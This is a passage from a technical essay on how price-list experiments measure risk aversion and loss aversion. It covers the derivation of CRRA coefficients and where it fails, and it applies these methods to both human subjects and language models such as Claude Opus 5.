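The conversion also depends on what L and H stand for. One part of their appendix defines them as the lowest and highest sure amounts in the list, and the next part treats them as the gamble's payoffs. The token list runs from 5 to 15, while the gamble pays 0 or 20. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent of 7.98 tokens on behalf of a person therefore gives a u of 0.40 if L and H are the payoffs, but 0.30 if they are the ends of the list. The formula works only with the payoffs, for which it correctly gives a premium of 20% of EV; using the ends of the list would give 40%.

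### A common scale does not make answers equal

Even a consistent agent can have a different u on different gambles. The square-root agent values the $6/$0, $8/$2 and $10/$0 gambles at $1.50, $4.50 and $2.50. Its u is 0.25, 0.42 and 0.25, and its EV-normalised score is 0.50, 0.10 and 0.50. On both measures, it is much less cautious on the $8/$2 gamble because that gamble guarantees at least $2. By contrast, an agent that values money linearly but gives the better payoff a decision weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5 has a u of 0.40 on every even-odds gamble.

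A model that is more cautious in one scenario than in another may therefore be reacting to the numbers rather than the story. To separate the two, Mikaelson and colleagues first gave each model sixteen dollar gambles with no story, with expected values from $4 to $200 and relative spreads from 0.15 to 1. They fitted a surface that predicts the model's u from those two properties, then subtracted the prediction from its u in each scenario to estimate the scenario's effect. The correction is sensible, but it assumes that a model treats a gamble over teraflops or test scores as it would the same numbers in dollars. They checked that assumption by repeating some of the gambles in tokens. Two of the nine models, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3, gave clearly different answers in the two units.

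### Losses and reversed signs

For losses, the divisor has to be |EV|, because dividing by a negative EV would reverse the sign of the score. A risk-seeking respondent with a certainty equivalent of −$2.50 for an even chance of losing $6 or nothing scores −0.17 with |EV|, but would score +0.17 with EV. The position u doesn't need an absolute value, because H − L is positive whatever the signs of the payoffs. In this example, u is 3.50/6, or 0.58, which is on the risk-seeking side of 0.5.

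A loss can also be written as a positive number. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a subway extension will take 7.5 years with one construction method, and either 3 or 12 years with the other. A planner who would accept a sure 9 years to avoid the gamble is risk-averse, but 9 is more than the EV of 7.5, so the usual formula gives a negative score. Taking the absolute value of EV doesn't help, because EV is already positive. The analyst has to enter the years as negative numbers or reverse the sign afterwards. Mikaelson and colleagues correct for direction when they compute their overall profiles.

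Dividing by EV does not work for mixed gambles. Someone who is indifferent between $0 and an even chance of winning $12 or losing $8 has a premium equal to the gamble's expected value of $2, so the score is 1. Someone who needs a prize of $16 to be indifferent also scores 1, despite being much more cautious. If the prize is $8, the expected value is zero and the score is undefined. The position u still distinguishes these three people, at 0.40, 0.33 and 0.50 respectively.

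The sign convention can change within a single paper. In Mikaelson and colleagues' study of stakes, the definition and the chart use the reversed sign, but the text beside the chart gives the cautious models' premiums as positive percentages, and the appendix defines the premium as EV − CE. The safest check is to find a model whose certainty equivalent is below the expected value of a gain gamble and see whether its premium is reported as positive or negative.

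### Unequal odds and irregular answers

The neat relationship between the scores holds only for two payoffs with even odds. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, asked 800 people to value gambles with many different probabilities. On a scale where the prize is 30 and the alternative is a sure amount, three of their averages come out as follows:

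| Chance of the prize | EV | Mean CE | (EV − CE)/EV | u | u if risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 6.33 | −1.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 15 | 12.74 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 24 | 15.86 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The first score would be impossible with even odds. At a 10% chance, the score can range from −9 to 1, so someone who overvalues the gamble can move the average much further than someone who undervalues it. The value of u that indicates risk neutrality also changes with the probability. A u of 0.53 would suggest slight risk seeking in an even-odds gamble, but at an 80% chance it indicates strong risk aversion. When the odds aren't even, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) times the distance between the payoffs, where p is the chance of the prize. It therefore no longer equals half that distance, and u is no longer a simple function of κ.

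All of these scores also need a single certainty equivalent. If a model takes the sure amount at 7 tokens, gambles at 8 and takes the sure amount again at 9, a fitted curve will still produce a number, but it won't be a single point where the model switches from gambling to taking the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues discard such a result only if the share of choices for the sure amount falls by more than 5 percentage points and more than 2.25 standard errors between neighbouring rows.

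Even when the curve is regular, its midpoint doesn't show how gradually a model switches. Two models could both have a certainty equivalent of 7.5, even if one switches completely between 7 and 8 tokens and the other switches gradually over half the list. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore separately report the width of the range of sure amounts over which the share of sure choices rises from 25% to 75%.

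### What a score describes

Like Dean and Ortoleva with their score, Mikaelson and colleagues treat u as a description of behaviour, not an estimate of an underlying parameter. They doubt that language models have one stable utility function to estimate.

That restraint is justified, because very different respondents can have the same score. Three respondents could all value the $10/$0 gamble at $4: an agent with a CRRA coefficient of about 0.24, an agent with linear utility that gives the better payoff a weight of 0.4, and a model that accepts any sure amount of at least 40% of the top prize. All three would score 0.20, and we couldn't tell from the score why they answered as they did. On the $8/$2 gamble, their certainty equivalents would be about $4.76, $4.40 and $3.20, respectively.

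## From a switch point to a CRRA coefficient: the derivation and where it fails

We can't use a respondent's answer on one gamble to predict the answer on another without assuming something about how the respondent values money. The usual assumption is CRRA utility, which Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, describes as the most widely used family for fitting utility functions to data. Under this assumption, a short calculation turns a certainty equivalent into a coefficient r, which we can use to predict how the respondent will value other gambles. But the same answer can give very different coefficients on different gambles, and r also reflects things unrelated to the curvature of utility.

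### The derivation

Take a gamble that pays H or nothing at even odds. The certainty equivalent has the same utility as the gamble has on average. If r is below 1, the utility of nothing is 0 and the divisor 1 − r cancels, which leaves

CE^(1−r) = ½ H^(1−r).

Dividing by H^(1−r) and taking logarithms gives

(1 − r) ln(H/CE) = ln 2, so r = 1 − ln 2 / ln(H/CE).

For a certainty equivalent of $4 on the $10/$0 gamble, 1 − r = ln 2 / ln(10/4) = 0.693/0.916 = 0.756, so r is about 0.24. The prize and the certainty equivalent affect r only through their ratio.

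The $8/$2 gamble is harder, because both payoffs have some utility:

2 × CE^(1−r) = 8^(1−r) + 2^(1−r).

The unknown r now appears in three exponents with different bases, so the equation generally can't be solved for r algebraically. A computer has to try a value of r, work out the certainty equivalent it implies, and adjust r until that matches the reported one. A few cases are easy to work out by hand. When r = 1, utility is logarithmic and the certainty equivalent is the geometric mean of the payoffs, √(8 × 2) = 4, so an answer of $4 gives r = 1. When r = 0.5 the certainty equivalent is $4.50, and when r = 2 it is $3.20.

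The $8/$2 and $10/$0 lists have the same expected value and the same sure amounts, so they show clearly how much the coefficient depends on the gamble:

| Certainty equivalent | (EV − CE)/EV | r on $8/$2 | r on $10/$0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 0.50 | 4.04 | 0.50 |
| $3.00 | 0.40 | 2.36 | 0.42 |
| $3.50 | 0.30 | 1.57 | 0.34 |
| $4.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| $4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| $5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
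| $5.50 | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.16 |
| $6.00 | −0.20 | −1.26 | −0.36 |
| $7.00 | −0.40 | −4.19 | −0.94 |

A CRRA agent compares payoffs by their ratios. The ratio of $8 to $2 is four, but the ratio of $10 to $0 is infinite, so even slight curvature makes the $10/$0 gamble unattractive. A certainty equivalent of $4 therefore implies a coefficient four times as large for the $8/$2 gamble as for the $10/$0 gamble.

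The score and the coefficient are easy to confuse because some papers use the same name for both. Toubia and colleagues report a mean "risk aversion coefficient" of 0.12, but this is the EV-normalised score. A score of 0.12 corresponds to an r of 0.16 on the $10/$0 gamble and 0.60 on the $8/$2 gamble. Using 0.12 as r in a CRRA utility function would therefore understate the respondents' risk aversion.

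### Gambles that can pay nothing

When r is 1 or more, CRRA utility falls without limit as the payoff approaches zero. A gamble with any chance of paying nothing then has an average utility of minus infinity, and the agent would trade it for any positive amount. So any positive certainty equivalent on the $10/$0 gamble gives an r below 1. Even someone who would sell an even chance of $10 for one cent has an r of only 0.90, and under CRRA the same person would still value the $8/$2 gamble at $4.10.

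The prediction in the other direction is no better. A person who first accepts the money at $4 on the $8/$2 list has an r of at least 1. The formula predicts that the same person would give up the $10/$0 gamble for a cent.

Researchers who know that zero payoffs cause trouble sometimes overcorrect by considering only values of r below 1. Wakker illustrates the problem with an invented example in which a person values gambles between living 50 more years and living 10. The certainty equivalent is 29 years when the chance of 50 is 75%, 19 years at 50%, and 13.5 years at 25%. If a researcher tries only coefficients below 1, the predictions fall only to about 33.4, 22.4 and 15.0 years as r approaches 1. The researcher concludes that CRRA fits badly and turns to CARA, which does better. But an r of 1.52 predicts 29.01, 18.98 and 13.42 years, which is closer than CARA can get. Wakker reports having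 seen several attempts to fit the power family fail for this reason.

As a rule of thumb, Wakker suggests that the extreme behaviour near zero stops being a problem once the lowest payoff is at least about a tenth of the highest. The $8/$2 gamble meets this threshold easily, but the $6/$0, $10/$0 and 20-token gambles do not, and neither does Option B in Holt and Laury's list, which pays $3.85 or $0.10.

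### Where zero is

One remedy that Wakker mentions is to add a small amount to every payoff before applying the formula, so that nothing is ever worth exactly zero. The amount is supposed to be small enough not to distort the results. For the person who values the $10/$0 gamble at $4, the coefficient depends heavily on it:

| Added to every payoff | r |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| $0.10 | 0.27 |
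| $1 | 0.38 |
| $10 | 1.17 |
| $100 | 8.6 |
| $1,000 | 83 |

The larger amounts can stand for the respondent's existing wealth, as researchers in macroeconomics and finance often assume. The person behaves identically in every row, but the coefficient ranges from mild risk aversion to a value that would be absurdly high in any study of household savings. Giving up $1 on a $10 gamble is a small sacrifice for someone with $1,000, so a CRRA agent will do it only if its utility curves very sharply around $1,000. Wakker gives a similar example, in which an agent gives up 1 unit of expected value to avoid an even chance of 200 or 400. This implies a coefficient of 0.06, but if the agent already has 100,000 units, the same choice implies a coefficient of 20.

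For people, an economist can defend using household wealth, monthly income or the money in the experiment, and researchers can measure the first two. A language model has no wealth or income to measure. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that models can't currently use money to get resources for themselves and don't need it to keep running, so money may not serve any of their goals. When the model chooses for a user, the user's wealth might be relevant, but the prompt seldom gives it.

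Most experimenters apply the formula to the payoffs alone, which amounts to choosing the first row of the table. This convention is harmless as long as every comparison uses it. But it is a mistake to compare a model's 0.24 with a coefficient that a finance paper estimated from total wealth and conclude that the model is less risk-averse than investors.

### Rows, ties and the ends of the list

A price list gives a range of certainty equivalents, and therefore a range of coefficients. Someone who keeps the $6/$0 gamble at $2.25 and takes the money at $2.50 has an r between 0.21 and 0.29. On the $10/$0 list, a first acceptance at $4 gives a similarly narrow range, 0.24 to 0.29. On the $8/$2 list, a first acceptance at $4 gives a range of 1.00 to 1.27. All three lists have rows 25 cents apart, but a careless click that moves the switch point by one row changes the estimate of r about five times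 as much on the $8/$2 list as on the $10/$0 list.

The steps between rows also translate unevenly within a list. These are the limits that each list can measure:

| List | r at the first sure amount | r at the last sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| $6/$0 | 0.72 | −2.80 |
| $8/$2 | 4.04 | −4.19 |
| $10/$0 | 0.50 | −0.94 |

A person who takes 50 cents on the first row of the $6/$0 list could have any r from 0.72 up to 1. A person who takes the money only on the last row, at $5, could have any r from −2.80 to −0.71, a range nearly three times as wide as all the risk-averse rows together. A few people who switch on the last row can therefore change the average r a lot. If the analyst uses the accepted amount as the certainty equivalent, one of them cancels out almost four people who switch on the first row. With EV-normalised scores, which are −0.67 for the last row and 0.83 for the first, one person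 who switches on the last row would not fully cancel out even one who switches on the first.

The limits also explain why one respondent can look ordinary on one list and extreme on another. A CRRA agent with r = 0.8 values the $8/$2 gamble at $4.20 and switches near the middle. It values the $6/$0 gamble at 19 cents and the $10/$0 gamble at 31 cents, so on those lists it chooses the sure amount on every row and there is no switch point to convert.

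Ties cause a smaller problem. A risk-neutral model that takes the money at the tie can get a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 tokens, which converts to an r of 0.07. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval runs from just above 0 to 0.13. Taking the money at the tie matters more on the $8/$2 list, where a risk-neutral person who keeps the gamble at $4.75 and takes the $5 gets an r of about 0.13 if the analyst uses the midpoint between the two rows.

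When Claude Opus 5 chooses for a person, it switches at 7.98 tokens, which converts to an r of 0.25 (interval 0.23 to 0.26). On the $8/$2 gamble, the same r would give a certainty equivalent of about $4.75, which most readers would call nearly risk-neutral.

### Probability weights that look like curvature

The derivation assumes that the respondent gives each payoff a weight of exactly one half. Suppose instead that a respondent values money linearly but gives the better payoff a weight of 0.42, which is what Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting function gives for an even chance. This respondent values the $10/$0 gamble at $4.20 and the $8/$2 gamble at $4.52. The formula converts these values to r = 0.20 and r = 0.48, although the true r is 0 in both cases.

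The $6/$0 gamble also gives 0.20. The agreement between the two gambles with a zero payoff does not support CRRA, because any respondent who values each such gamble at a fixed share of its prize will produce it. An analyst who had only those two gambles might mistake the agreement for support, and only the $8/$2 list can expose that error.

Curvature and weighting normally occur together, and the formula combines both effects in its estimate of r. A person with Tversky and Kahneman's median value function, x^0.88, has a true r of 0.12. If that person also has the median weights, the formula gives an r of 0.30 on the $10/$0 gamble and 0.59 on the $8/$2 gamble.

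Such a coefficient predicts poorly when the odds change. An r of 0.20 implies a certainty equivalent of 56 cents for a 10% chance of $10, which is below the expected value of $1. The respondent with linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's weights would value that chance at $1.86, because their weighting function underweights a 50% chance but overweights a 10% chance.

Because probability weighting also shapes risk attitudes, Wakker prefers to say that the coefficient measures the concavity of utility rather than risk aversion. This wording would improve papers on language models, where readers have even less reason than usual to assume that choices reflect the stated probabilities without distortion.

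### When answers vary

The derivation so far assumes that each respondent has one certainty equivalent, but real answers vary from one attempt to the next. The standard model of this variation assumes that the chance of choosing an option depends on how far its utility exceeds the other's. The softmax formula, which a language model uses to pick its next token, has this form. With CRRA utility, this model implies that a respondent with a higher r may choose the safe option less often, even though a higher r means greater risk aversion.

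If the difference in CRRA utility between a sure $5 and the $8/$2 gamble is entered directly into the softmax formula at a temperature of 1, a risk-neutral respondent takes the $5 half the time. The share rises to 56% at r = 0.7, then falls to 53% at r = 2 and 50.5% at r = 4. At high coefficients, the utility curve is so flat beyond the first dollar or two that the options have nearly the same utility, and choices are mostly random. Someone who fitted r to these percentages could not tell a highly risk-averse respondent from a nearly risk-neutral one.

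Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that this is a general property of CRRA and CARA when everyone's choices are equally noisy. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that letting the noise differ between people does not remove it. In their example, Anne has a coefficient of 0.8, and Bob has a coefficient of 0.3 and twice Anne's noise variance. Given a choice between a sure $8 and an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the $8 60% of the time and Bob 57%, as expected from her higher coefficient. Tripling all the payoffs reverses the order, with Anne taking the safe option 62% of the time and Bob 65%.

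The reversal comes from the power function. Tripling every payoff multiplies a CRRA utility difference by 3^(1−r), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob, so Bob's mild preference for safety grows more relative to his noise than Anne's does relative to hers. An analyst who estimated both coefficients from the tripled gambles would still find Bob more risk-tolerant, even though he chose the safe option more often.

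Sung and Wincelberg also let the noise vary between pairs of options, and they test applying it to certainty equivalents instead of utilities. Reversals remain as long as the noise changes smoothly with the payoffs. They advise choosing another family of utility functions that avoids the problem, such as a mixture of two CRRA functions.

This objection matters most when r and the noise are estimated together from all the percentages in a list, which is tempting with language models because repeated answers cost so little to collect. A coefficient calculated only from the sure amount that a respondent accepts exactly half the time, such as the 50% crossing of a fitted curve, does rise with risk aversion, because the two options have equal utility at that point however noisy the choices are. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem in their portfolio task. Citing Apesteguia and Ballester, they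 require utility to be a linear function of the risk parameter, so that a higher parameter always moves the comparison in the same direction. Their estimates are therefore not CRRA coefficients and can't be compared directly with them.

### The loss-aversion ratio and its units

Once the analyst has estimated curvature from the gain lists and the loss lists, the prize x at which a respondent is indifferent between $0 and the mixed gamble, with its possible loss of $8, gives the loss-aversion coefficient,

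λ = −U_G(x) / U_L(−8),

where U_G is the utility function for gains and U_L is the one for losses before any extra weight on losses. Toubia and colleagues calculate this ratio three times, once for each pair of matching gain and loss lists, and take the average.

The two functions can be written as powers, U_G(x) = x^(1−r_G) and U_L(−y) = −y^(1−r_L). A positive r_L means that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, which makes the respondent risk-seeking over losses. If r_G and r_L are equal, λ is (x/8)^(1−r), which is the same whether the payoffs are in dollars or cents. If they differ, λ depends on the unit. Suppose r_G is 0.2, r_L is 0, and the respondent is indifferent when the prize is $8. Then λ is 8^0.8/8, or 0.66, in dollars, but the same answers in cents give 800^0.8/800, or 0.26.

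In general, multiplying the payoffs by k multiplies λ by k^(r_L − r_G), because λ in this formula is the weight of losing one unit relative to gaining one unit. That unit is a dollar when payoffs are in dollars and a cent when they are in cents. When gains and losses have different curvature, the ratio changes with the amount. In this example, a loss of $8 weighs exactly as much as a gain of $8, but the formula extrapolates to amounts that were not on the list.

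Dividing each power by 1 − r, as the usual CRRA formula does, also changes the result when the coefficients differ. With the division, the same respondent's λ is 0.82 in dollars and 0.33 in cents.

The distortion can make a cautious person look reckless. A respondent might be moderately risk-averse over both gains (r_G = 0.3) and losses (r_L = −0.3), and refuse the mixed gamble until the prize reaches $16. Most people would call that loss-averse. With power utility and amounts in dollars, λ is 0.47, as if losses counted for less than half as much as gains. If the analyst measures amounts in units of $8 instead, λ is 1.62.

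Wakker and Köbberling's *An index of Loss Aversion* (2005) proposes an index that is independent of the unit of payment and separates loss aversion from both basic utility and probability weighting. Charles-Cadogan's *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as a ratio of marginal utilities, the slope of utility for losses divided by the slope for gains. The slopes should be compared at the reference point, where the utility function has a kink, but CRRA is awkward there too. With r_G = 0.2 and r_L = 0, the slope for gains grows without limit as the amount approaches zero while the slope for losses stays constant, so the ratio falls to zero. To keep λ meaningful, an analyst who uses power functions should give gains and losses the same exponent. If the two need different curvatures, the analyst should choose a utility family whose slopes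 at zero are finite, such as CARA.

Probability weighting also distorts the estimate of λ. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* warns that a purely behavioural definition of loss aversion can confuse it with differences in probability weighting and utility curvature between gains and losses. A respondent with linear utility who gives the winning half of the mixed gamble a weight of 0.42 and the losing half a weight of 0.50 needs a prize of $9.52 to accept the gamble. The formula then gives a λ of 1.19, even though this respondent values a dollar lost the same as a dollar won.

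### The loss-aversion scores in Twin-2K-500

Toubia and colleagues report a median λ of 0.89, a mean of 0.96 and a range from 0.06 to 6.35 for their 2,058 adults. Taken literally, the median means that a typical American weighs losses slightly less than gains, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's median was 2.25. The scoring rule is a likely explanation for the difference.

In the lists for gains, the money is on the right and increases from row to row, so the switch point is the lowest amount at which someone chooses the option on the right. In the mixed list, the gamble is on the left and improves from row to row, while the option on the right is always $0. The appendix still defines x as the lowest amount at which the person chooses the option on the right. If someone takes the $0 at $7, $8 and $9 and accepts the gamble from $10 on, this definition makes x $7, the first row of the list, when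 the correct value for the formula is about $10.

Under the printed rule, everyone who starts by choosing $0 and later switches to the gamble gets x = 7. With linear utility, λ is then 7/8, or 0.875, and with a curvature of 0.12 for both gains and losses it is 0.89. Both values are very close to the reported median. Under the rule that the formula requires, a person with linear utility and a single switch could not have a λ below 1, because someone who accepted the gamble at $7 would accept it on every row and never switch.

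This is an inference from the wording and the summary figures. The scoring program may use the correct row even though the appendix describes the wrong one, and differences in curvature could also bring the median below 1, as the example of the cautious respondent shows. The data are public, so anyone can check this by recalculating λ from the first row on which each person accepts the gamble.

If the program does follow the appendix, the scores contain almost no information about loss aversion. Nearly everyone has the same x, so their scores differ only because their estimated curvatures differ. The wide range of scores points to curvature under either rule, since linear utility would keep λ between 0.875 and 2.5. Both rules also have a problem with anyone who first accepts $4 or less on the $8/$2 list. That person's r_G is at least 1, and prospect theory requires utility to be zero at the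 reference point, which is impossible for a power function with that coefficient.

### The case for fitting a coefficient

r is still useful because it yields predictions that can turn out to be wrong. A certainty equivalent of $4 on the $10/$0 gamble gives an r of 0.24, which, unlike a score of 0.20, implies a certainty equivalent of $40 for an even chance of $100, $1.60 for a 25% chance of $10, and about $4.76 for the $8/$2 gamble. If the predictions hold, the experimenter can summarise a whole set of choices with one number and use it for gambles that no one has tried. Wakker notes that CRRA often fits data better than the alternatives, and in his example of the life-duration gambles, one parameter reproduces three answers to within a tenth of a year.

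The test needs gambles that differ in more than scale, and the $8/$2 and $10/$0 lists already provide them. A CRRA respondent who first accepts $4 on the $10/$0 list should value the $8/$2 gamble at between $4.71 and $4.76, allowing for the width of the rows. No single r fits a respondent who first accepts $4 on both lists, and averaging the two coefficients would hide that inconsistency, which is the most informative thing about the answers.

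Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, show how much an untested functional form can matter. They gave 72 people a version of Holt and Laury's list in which the safe option paid $16 or $21 and the risky one paid $1 or $38.50. About 69% made at least five safe choices, which counts as risk aversion under CRRA. Six safe choices, for example, imply an r between 0.37 and 0.64. But the number of safe choices only restricts how the utilities of $16 and $21 relate to those of $1 and $38.50. Many utility functions fit that restriction, including some that are steep in one place and flat in another, and assuming CRRA selects a single smooth curve among them.

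The same people then faced gambles over the same four prizes. In each of six rounds, they compared one gamble with two others that had the same average payoff but were more spread out. One of these moved the probability of the $16 prize to the prizes on either side of it, and the other did the same with the $21 prize. Anyone with concave utility prefers the original gamble in both comparisons. People chose it both times in only 30% of the rounds, and only two of the 72 made the same pair of choices in all six. The number of safe choices people made on the price list did not predict who would choose as concave utility requires.

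Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the CRRA assumption raises the share of "risk averse" choices from 30% to almost 70%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the first figure counts pairs of choices and the second counts people. A pair counts as risk-averse only if both choices are consistent with risk aversion, so a mildly risk-averse person who sometimes errs will often fail, and someone choosing at random would pass a quarter of the time. But this doesn't easily explain why people who made more safe choices didn't pass the pair test more often, as they should have if the number of safe choices measured concavity even roughly.

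Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that language models have a stable utility function. If a model lacks one, an r estimated from one gamble can't be used to predict its choice in the next.

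## What price lists have shown about people

Researchers often judge whether a model is cautious or reckless by comparing its risk score with human scores. The human scores also come from price lists, so the comparison depends on how well the lists measure people. Most people look risk-averse on these lists, but economists still disagree about why.

### Real and imaginary stakes

Holt and Laury gave their ten-row list to 212 people, mostly students. A risk-neutral person would choose the safer option four times. At the original stakes, with a top prize of $3.85, about two-thirds chose it more often than that, roughly a quarter chose it exactly four times, and fewer than one in ten chose it less often.

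Holt and Laury then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90. At the highest stakes, the safer option paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9. To keep earlier winnings from affecting the results, they required people to give up what they had won on the small list before playing for large amounts, and nobody refused. Of the 150 people who faced real payoffs at 20 times the original level, 84 became more cautious and 20 became less cautious. More than 80% of the choices fell in the risk-averse range. But when the large payoffs were hypothetical, people answered much as they had at small stakes, even at 90 times the original level.

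Under CRRA, multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change how often people choose the safer option, so the results with real money contradict CRRA. Holt and Laury instead fitted a more flexible utility function, in which relative risk aversion rises with the stake.

Language models normally earn nothing, so people's choices over hypothetical payoffs are the closer comparison. Several of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became more cautious as hypothetical stakes rose, whereas Holt and Laury's subjects did so only when the money was real. A model and an unpaid person may therefore make similar choices on a $4 list but quite different ones on a $400 list.

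Because the small list always came first, critics suggested that task order had influenced the results. Holt and Laury ran new sessions in 2005 to remove this problem and again found more risk aversion when the choices were paid. Other researchers have had mixed results, and some found no difference between paid and unpaid choices.

### What safe choices reflect

Even with real money, the number of safe choices reveals little about the curvature of utility. Drichoutis and Lusk (2016), in *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?*, point out that Holt and Laury's list uses ten different probabilities but only four amounts of money. If w(p) is the decision weight on the higher payoff, a person prefers the safer option when

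w(p) / (1 − w(p)) < [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)].

The right-hand side is the same on every row. For someone who values money linearly, it is 1.50/1.85, or 0.81. If that person also takes probabilities at face value, the left-hand side first exceeds 0.81 on the fifth row, where it equals 1, so they make four safe choices. If they instead weight probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's function with a γ of 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.71 on the fifth row and 0.88 on the sixth, so they make five safe choices. An analyst who assumed CRRA would then infer an r between about 0.15 and 0.41 instead of the true value of 0.

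To learn more about curvature, Drichoutis and Lusk built a second list in which every probability is 50% and the payoffs change from row to row. They gave both lists to 100 students at the University of Ioannina in Greece, at the original stakes and at five times the original. On Holt and Laury's list, the estimates of r were 0.004 and −0.135, neither significantly different from zero. The estimates of γ were about 0.50 and 0.45, so probability weighting accounted for all of the students' apparent caution. On the second list, the estimate of r at the higher stakes was 0.23, which was significantly different from zero.

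They then combined γ from Holt and Laury's list with r from the new one to predict the same students' choices on a third list. The combination generally gave higher probabilities to the choices people actually made than the estimates from either list alone did, but it predicted hardly any more choices correctly. Like their new list, an even-odds certainty-equivalent list uses many amounts of money and one probability, so it contains more information about curvature than Holt and Laury's list does. A distorted weight on the 50% chance can still be mistaken for curvature, though.

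Probability weighting may also explain part of the results of Goeree and García-Pola's test for concave utility. The number of safe choices did not predict those results. The most common pattern, in 36% of rounds, was to reject the gamble that spread out the $16 prize but accept the one that spread out the $21 prize. Goeree and García-Pola interpret this to mean that the utility curve is flattest between $16 and $21.

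But the gambles also differed in their small probabilities. In three of the six rounds, spreading out the $21 prize created a 2% to 14% chance of the top prize, $38.50. In the other three, spreading out the $16 prize created a 4% to 16% chance of the worst prize, $1. Someone who overweights small probabilities would be drawn to the chance of $38.50 and put off by the chance of $1, even if their utility were a straight line. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using safe choices to measure curvature than it is about the shape of people's utility.

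### Prices, lists and single choices

People's risk attitudes also depend on how an experimenter asks about them. Holt and Laury cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which people asked high prices to sell a gamble, which implies risk seeking, but offered low prices to buy one, which implies risk aversion. Holt and Laury asked for choices instead of prices partly to avoid this problem.

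In the fourfold pattern, one of the best-known findings about risk, people tend to be risk-averse about likely gains and unlikely losses, but risk-seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, found this pattern when people priced gambles, but not when they chose between a gamble and its expected value.

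In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) also asked for single choices, between a chance of winning $30 and a sure amount $1 above or below the gamble's expected value. Subjects took the sure amount more than half the time on average, even when the chance of winning was only 10%, where the fourfold pattern predicts risk seeking.

Each row of a certainty-equivalent list is a choice, and the rows together produce a price. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that online workers chose a gamble over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list than when it stood alone. They suggest that when the experimenter will pay for one row at random, people treat the list as one larger gamble instead of a set of separate decisions. Someone who does not follow expected utility theory may then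 answer a row differently than they would if it stood alone.

### Anomalies without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the usual departures from expected value have anything to do with risk. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money, and a person received the contents of one box opened at random. In one gamble, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. Its "mirror" used the same boxes, but the person received the average of all 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A mirror requires the same arithmetic as the gamble but involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than its average is a mistake.

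In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online filled in price lists for twelve gambles and their mirrors. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. Oprea measured loss aversion with mixed lists like Dean and Ortoleva's, and in the mirrors it was about 80% as strong as in the gambles. The mirror of an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10 pays a sure $2, so someone who rejects it is turning down $2.

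People who departed furthest from expected value in the gambles tended to do so in the mirrors too, with a correlation of 0.68. A theory based purely on risk preferences predicts the usual anomalies in gambles but not in mirrors, and only 14% of people showed that pattern. Oprea concludes that the anomalies come largely from the difficulty of combining several amounts into one value. Making the arithmetic easier had little effect, so he thinks people take shortcuts to avoid the effort of setting up the problem.

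He also repeated the experiment with a method in which people state a value directly and a random draw determines whether they trade. Changing the method moved valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

These results are hard to interpret if people did not understand the mirrors. Banki and three colleagues reanalysed the data, and one of them describes their findings on the research blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median person valued mirrors at their average and gambles as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

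Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. People who choose a row at random land near the middle of the list on average. Their answers therefore overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which has an expected value of $2.50, and undervalue a 90% chance, which has an expected value of $22.50. For losses, random answers overstate how bad an unlikely loss is and understate how bad a likely one is.

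According to Bernheim and colleagues, Oprea replied that inattentive people take the same shortcuts in every task, and that feedback on the quiz corrected people's misunderstandings. Bernheim and colleagues tested both claims as part of a set of experiments with more than 4,000 people. One experiment, with 1,200 people, used tasks modelled on Oprea's. The table shows how often people chose the plainly stated sure amount over the alternative. Someone who always chose the higher average payoff would choose the sure amount half the time.

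| Group | Alternative was a gamble | Alternative was riskless |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, after describing each option's payoffs | 74% | 55% |
| Tasks like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Tasks like Oprea's, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Tasks like Oprea's, people with comprehension errors | 75% | 58% |
| Tasks like Oprea's, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

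With gambles, people with no comprehension errors took the sure amount slightly more often than people who made errors. This is evidence against the idea that careless people simply took the same shortcut everywhere, which predicts that those without errors would look less risk-averse with gambles as well. In the main experiment, people who made mistakes on the quiz were more likely to misdescribe riskless tasks later, so the feedback did not fully work.

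This is strong evidence that ordinary risk aversion is more than confusion about the task. It is less informative about the fourfold pattern or loss aversion, which Bernheim and colleagues did not set out to study. They also caution that risky choices can still contain mistakes that their checks miss. Experiments with single choices between mirrors have also produced conflicting results. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which people treated mirrors and gambles almost identically, whereas Data Colada describes one by George Wu in which they treated the two very differently.

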